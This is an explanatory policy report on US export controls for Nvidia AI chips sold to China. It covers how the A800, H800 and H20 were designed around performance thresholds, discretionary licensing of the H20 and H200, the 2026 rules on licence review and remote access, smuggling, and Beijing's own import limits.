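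After the government stopped H20 sales, Nvidia (2025) reported that they had totalled $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, about 13 per cent of its sales of AI computing products by Epoch AI's estimate. It sold no H20s to China in the following quarter, according to Fortune (2025). The H20 was also less profitable than its American counterpart, the H100. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that the H20 cost more to make because of its larger memory but sold for half the price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*.

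### Evidence of shortage

Chinese developers bought many of these chips partly because they could not freely buy better ones. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Both IFP and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quote this remark. IFP uses it to argue for tighter controls, but Liang had no obvious reason to support that argument.

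Zhao and colleagues designed the network for V3 to connect up to 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They do not name the rules. DeepSeek could get good results from the H800's slower link and had a network ready for eight times as many chips, so it was probably limited more by the number of chips than by link speed. If so, the 2023 decision to end H800 sales did more harm to DeepSeek than the slower link Nvidia had chosen in response to the 2022 rule.

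### Chinese models in late 2026

DeepSeek's results date from 2024. Raschka (2026) made a more current comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model (one whose parameters anyone can download), he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

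Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with models they had not released, so the gap between Chinese and American developers could be larger than any of these figures.

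A gap of a few months doesn't show that the A800, H800 and H20 gave China nearly everything it needed, because Raschka compares scores and dates, not hardware, and Chinese companies had several other sources of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, drawing on Epoch AI's data, estimates that they bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 rule, though this estimate is less certain than those for the chips designed for China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad.

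Smuggling brought an unknown number of additional chips into China. Epoch AI estimates the number from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and, separately, from evidence of their resale inside China. It cites the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported from Nvidia.

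China's own chips matter more each year. According to IFP, Huawei obtained over two million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies and stockpiled a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 restriction. IFP expected Huawei's 910C to reach about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance. In 2025 Epoch AI still judged the domestic supply too scattered among developers and too prone to defects for the largest training runs. More recent figures from the market research firm IDC, reported by Tom's Hardware, put Chinese makers at 1.65 million AI chips, about half of them from Huawei, and Nvidia at 2.2 million. Licensed sales of Nvidia's faster H200 have so far added little. The first shipments had reached China by August 2026 and made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships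 first H200 chips to China* (2026).

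## Whether fixed thresholds can keep up with chip designers

Critics of American chip controls often cite the A800, H800 and H20 as evidence that fixed thresholds cannot keep up with chip designers. A published rule can set limits on only a few attributes of a chip, such as its arithmetic speed or link speed. Customers care how well the chip does a whole job, which also depends on other attributes. A manufacturer can therefore lower a restricted attribute until the chip is just below the threshold, while keeping or even improving everything else. The government then has to notice the new chip, decide that it matters and write another rule, which the manufacturer can design around in the same way.

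In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still enabled AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia already had samples of the H20 at the time. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at SemiAnalysis, similarly refers to chips that Nvidia "created to circumvent US rules".

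Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software lets Chinese laboratories do more and more with the chips they can lawfully buy, citing Tencent's use of H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model. If so, adding more chip attributes to the rule would not be enough, because the same hardware would yield better models each year. DeepSeek's work on the H800 partly supports this argument. But American developers can use the same methods on faster chips, so better software does not by itself remove the advantage that the controls protect.

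Whether a fixed threshold can keep up depends largely on how much performance a chip loses when its maker lowers the measured attribute. The A800 lost little, while the H20 lost most of its training speed. For the later RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia had to limit memory bandwidth as well. Large Chinese companies showed little interest in that chip, although Beijing was also discouraging purchases. Each attribute added to the thresholds leaves designers with fewer valuable ones to preserve, so the cycle of new rules and redesigned chips need not continue indefinitely.

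### Replies to the argument

Staying below a threshold is legal, and BIS had deliberately drawn the 2022 rule narrowly. But the thresholds allowed more than BIS wanted, and it revised the rule because it found that some permitted chips trained models nearly as well as restricted ones. Raimondo was in effect asking designers to follow the rule's purpose. That is harder to check a design against than a number, because engineers cannot tell in advance how an official will interpret it.

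Published figures also let a manufacturer work out from a datasheet whether a chip needs a licence, and BIS does not have to examine every sale. It can be expensive for a company when the government restricts a chip that complies with those figures, as it was for Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20. But the published figures also let Nvidia place the H20 just below the notification tier. A vaguer rule would make designers leave a wider margin, but it would also make lawful sales riskier for everyone else.

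A stronger defence of thresholds is that the second one limited the attribute it measured. The arithmetic performance of Nvidia's best chip for China fell by about 85 per cent between the H800 and the H20. Buyers partly made up for this by buying more chips. A million H20s have the combined peak arithmetic performance of about 150,000 H800s, but the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million. The 2023 rule therefore made training much more expensive for Chinese companies but did little to limit inference.

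Nvidia argues that withdrawing from China helps its Chinese rivals. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the United States benefits when Chinese companies rely on American technology, and that sales discourage China from developing its own, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). *Back to the Future* (July 2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the two policies behind this dispute. Under a "freeze-in-place" policy, the limit stays the same while American chips improve. Under a "sliding scale", the United States permits better chips as China's own improve, so that Nvidia always has something competitive to sell there.

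A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the newest chips every year, so it does not have to keep up with them. But once a Chinese manufacturer can match the permitted chips, the limit mainly keeps American companies out of the market. In 2025 Chinese manufacturers still seemed some way from matching them in quantity, though not necessarily in quality. Rhodium Group cited estimates that Huawei would produce between 200,000 and 700,000 or more AI chips that year, while Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million of its newest generation.

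A sliding limit that rises as Chinese chips improve gives Beijing another reason to subsidise them. Chinese companies also have to consider that Washington may tighten the controls again. Rhodium Group expected them to buy H20s for their immediate needs and keep investing in Huawei's alternative.

### Licensing at the government's discretion

The April 2025 letter on the H20 showed how a government can deal with redesigned chips without finding the right threshold. Once a chip needs a licence, officials can refuse one whatever the chip's specifications, and they can also change their minds. Huang met President Trump on 10 July 2025, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. The restriction had lasted 96 days. BIS had no rule to repeal, because it had never published one to put the letter into general effect.

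Officials gave conflicting accounts of the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that it was a concession in return for Chinese rare earth magnets, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. Rhodium Group reported that some officials now said the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. In April the government had justified the ban by the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that risk had not changed by July.

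In August 2025 the administration arranged for Nvidia and AMD to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales, or about $1,850 per H20 at the price implied by earlier orders. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

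For the H200, a much faster chip, Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25 per cent, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This time the government charged an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them into the United States before sending them to China. Such a payment gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which is hard to reconcile with a control meant to protect national security.

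### The January 2026 rule and tailored chips

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set out conditions for such licences. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips exported from the United States to China or Macau, if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS set the TPP limit less than 1 per cent above that chip's.

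A chip that falls below the new limits still needs an export license, unlike one that falls below the limits in 3A090. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. According to the rule's summary, a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Read strictly, this requirement would prevent Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit the limits.

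However, the regulatory text that follows contains no such cut-off date and discourages tailored designs in other ways. The applicant must report how many units it has shipped to American customers and explain any change to the specifications since launch. The total TPP of a given model exported to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China has a quota of zero.

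The quota is probably a better safeguard than the cut-off date. To sell 100,000 units of a new chip in China, Nvidia would first have to sell 200,000 in the United States, where customers can buy faster ones. Nvidia could still design a mid-range chip that fits under both limits if enough Americans wanted it. If officials enforce the date in the summary, Nvidia couldn't sell that chip in China, but the list of eligible chips would become steadily more outdated.

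Neither condition affects chips that need no licence. Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D to stay outside both 3A090 and the memory limit in the April 2025 letter, and it could still design such chips under the January rule. But the rule made them much less attractive by giving Nvidia a lawful way to sell a far better chip.

### Counting a whole data centre

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting computing power abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this in an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the aim as making it harder for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips.

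The rule is an end-use control with its own threshold. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP (the sum of the scores of all the chips involved), or about 758 H200s. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unit. The control also applies when an operator later reassigns existing chips to Chinese customers. Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

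A limit on chips' combined performance is much harder for a chip designer to evade than a limit on each chip, since two chips with half the performance add up to the same score. But a company could stay under it by renting up to the limit in each of several unconnected data centres, though it would need more than 130 of them to get the equivalent of 100,000 H200s. Dividing a training run this way is impractical because the chips must exchange data constantly. Serving users is much easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy of the finished model.

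The allowance at a single site, 758 H200s, is also enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H800, so the same training would take about five months on 758 H200s. The largest models of late 2026 need much more computation, so the limit restricts leading developers more than those a generation behind.

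Like the 2023 rule, the total leaves out memory bandwidth. It also applies only to chips already in 3A090 and to the servers containing them. The H20's specifications keep it outside 3A090, so an operator abroad could apparently fill a data centre with H20s, which are poorly suited to training models but reasonable for running them, and rent it to Chinese companies without reaching the new limit.

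Two other gaps in the controls do not depend on chip performance. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, because it did not consider them the same threat. The same chips can train language models, and although a change of use would require a licence, the operator would have to find out about it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

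In the same rule, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The early effects seem to have gone beyond what the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop all shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

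Location checks are aimed at smuggling. A chip could transmit its approximate location, or inspectors could visit the buildings where chips are supposed to be. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to verify that each chip remains at its authorised destination. In mid-2025 lawmakers were leaning towards physical audits. Chip-tracking bills were still proposals in the Senate in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House had passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access.

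Nvidia has meanwhile acted voluntarily. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a tool to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia also said it would make the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips verify who their users are and where they are. These checks could show that a restricted chip has been diverted. They would not have kept the A800, H800 or H20 out of China, because Nvidia sold those chips there openly.

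### How long each response took

The dates of the three chips show how much faster Nvidia moved than the government.

| Chip | From the rule to the first public report of the chip | From that report to a new control |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 1 month | 11 months |
| H800 | 5½ months | 7 months |
| H20 | 3 weeks | 17 months |

The first interval depends on when the public learned of a chip, but Nvidia had begun work earlier. For the H20, the second interval overstates the period of sales, because mass production began only in the second quarter of 2024, nine to twelve months before the letter arrived. Even that shorter period mattered, because at more than a million H20s in 2024, each month of delay meant over 80,000 more chips.

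Nvidia could move quickly because it was altering existing chips rather than designing new ones. BIS had to gather evidence, consult other departments and draft definitions that would apply to every manufacturer.

That explains the year between the first two rules better than it explains the H20. BIS can restrict a specific company's chip immediately by sending the company a letter, as it did in August 2022. Raimondo could therefore have acted almost as fast as she had threatened, and analysts had published the H20's specifications before she spoke. She left office in January 2025 without restricting the H20. The delay came from a decision not to act, or at least from a failure to decide, and a better formula would not have shortened it.

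Regulating remote access took even longer. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy, and the rule followed three years later. By then the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for restricting chip exports to the company too late, as ABC News reported. BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one and directed its release.

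### Beijing's limits on the H200

Sales of the H200 to China were small at first, even though Washington was willing to license it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

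Kress gave no reason, but China had been restricting imports. The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

Rhodium Group anticipated this in 2025, when it doubted that Beijing would let Chinese developers come to depend on American chips. It noted that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already technically barred new H20 installations. The H200 episode weakens Nvidia's case for selling to China, because Beijing was protecting domestic manufacturers even when the American chips were available. It does not refute the claim, which Rhodium also accepts, that the 2022 controls made China more determined to replace American chips. In the autumn of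 2026, Chinese import approval was limiting lawful H200 sales more than any American threshold was.

Huang resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive later that month. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would support efforts in Congress to decide which chips companies may export to countries of concern, and in what quantities. Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December did not mention resuming H200 shipments.
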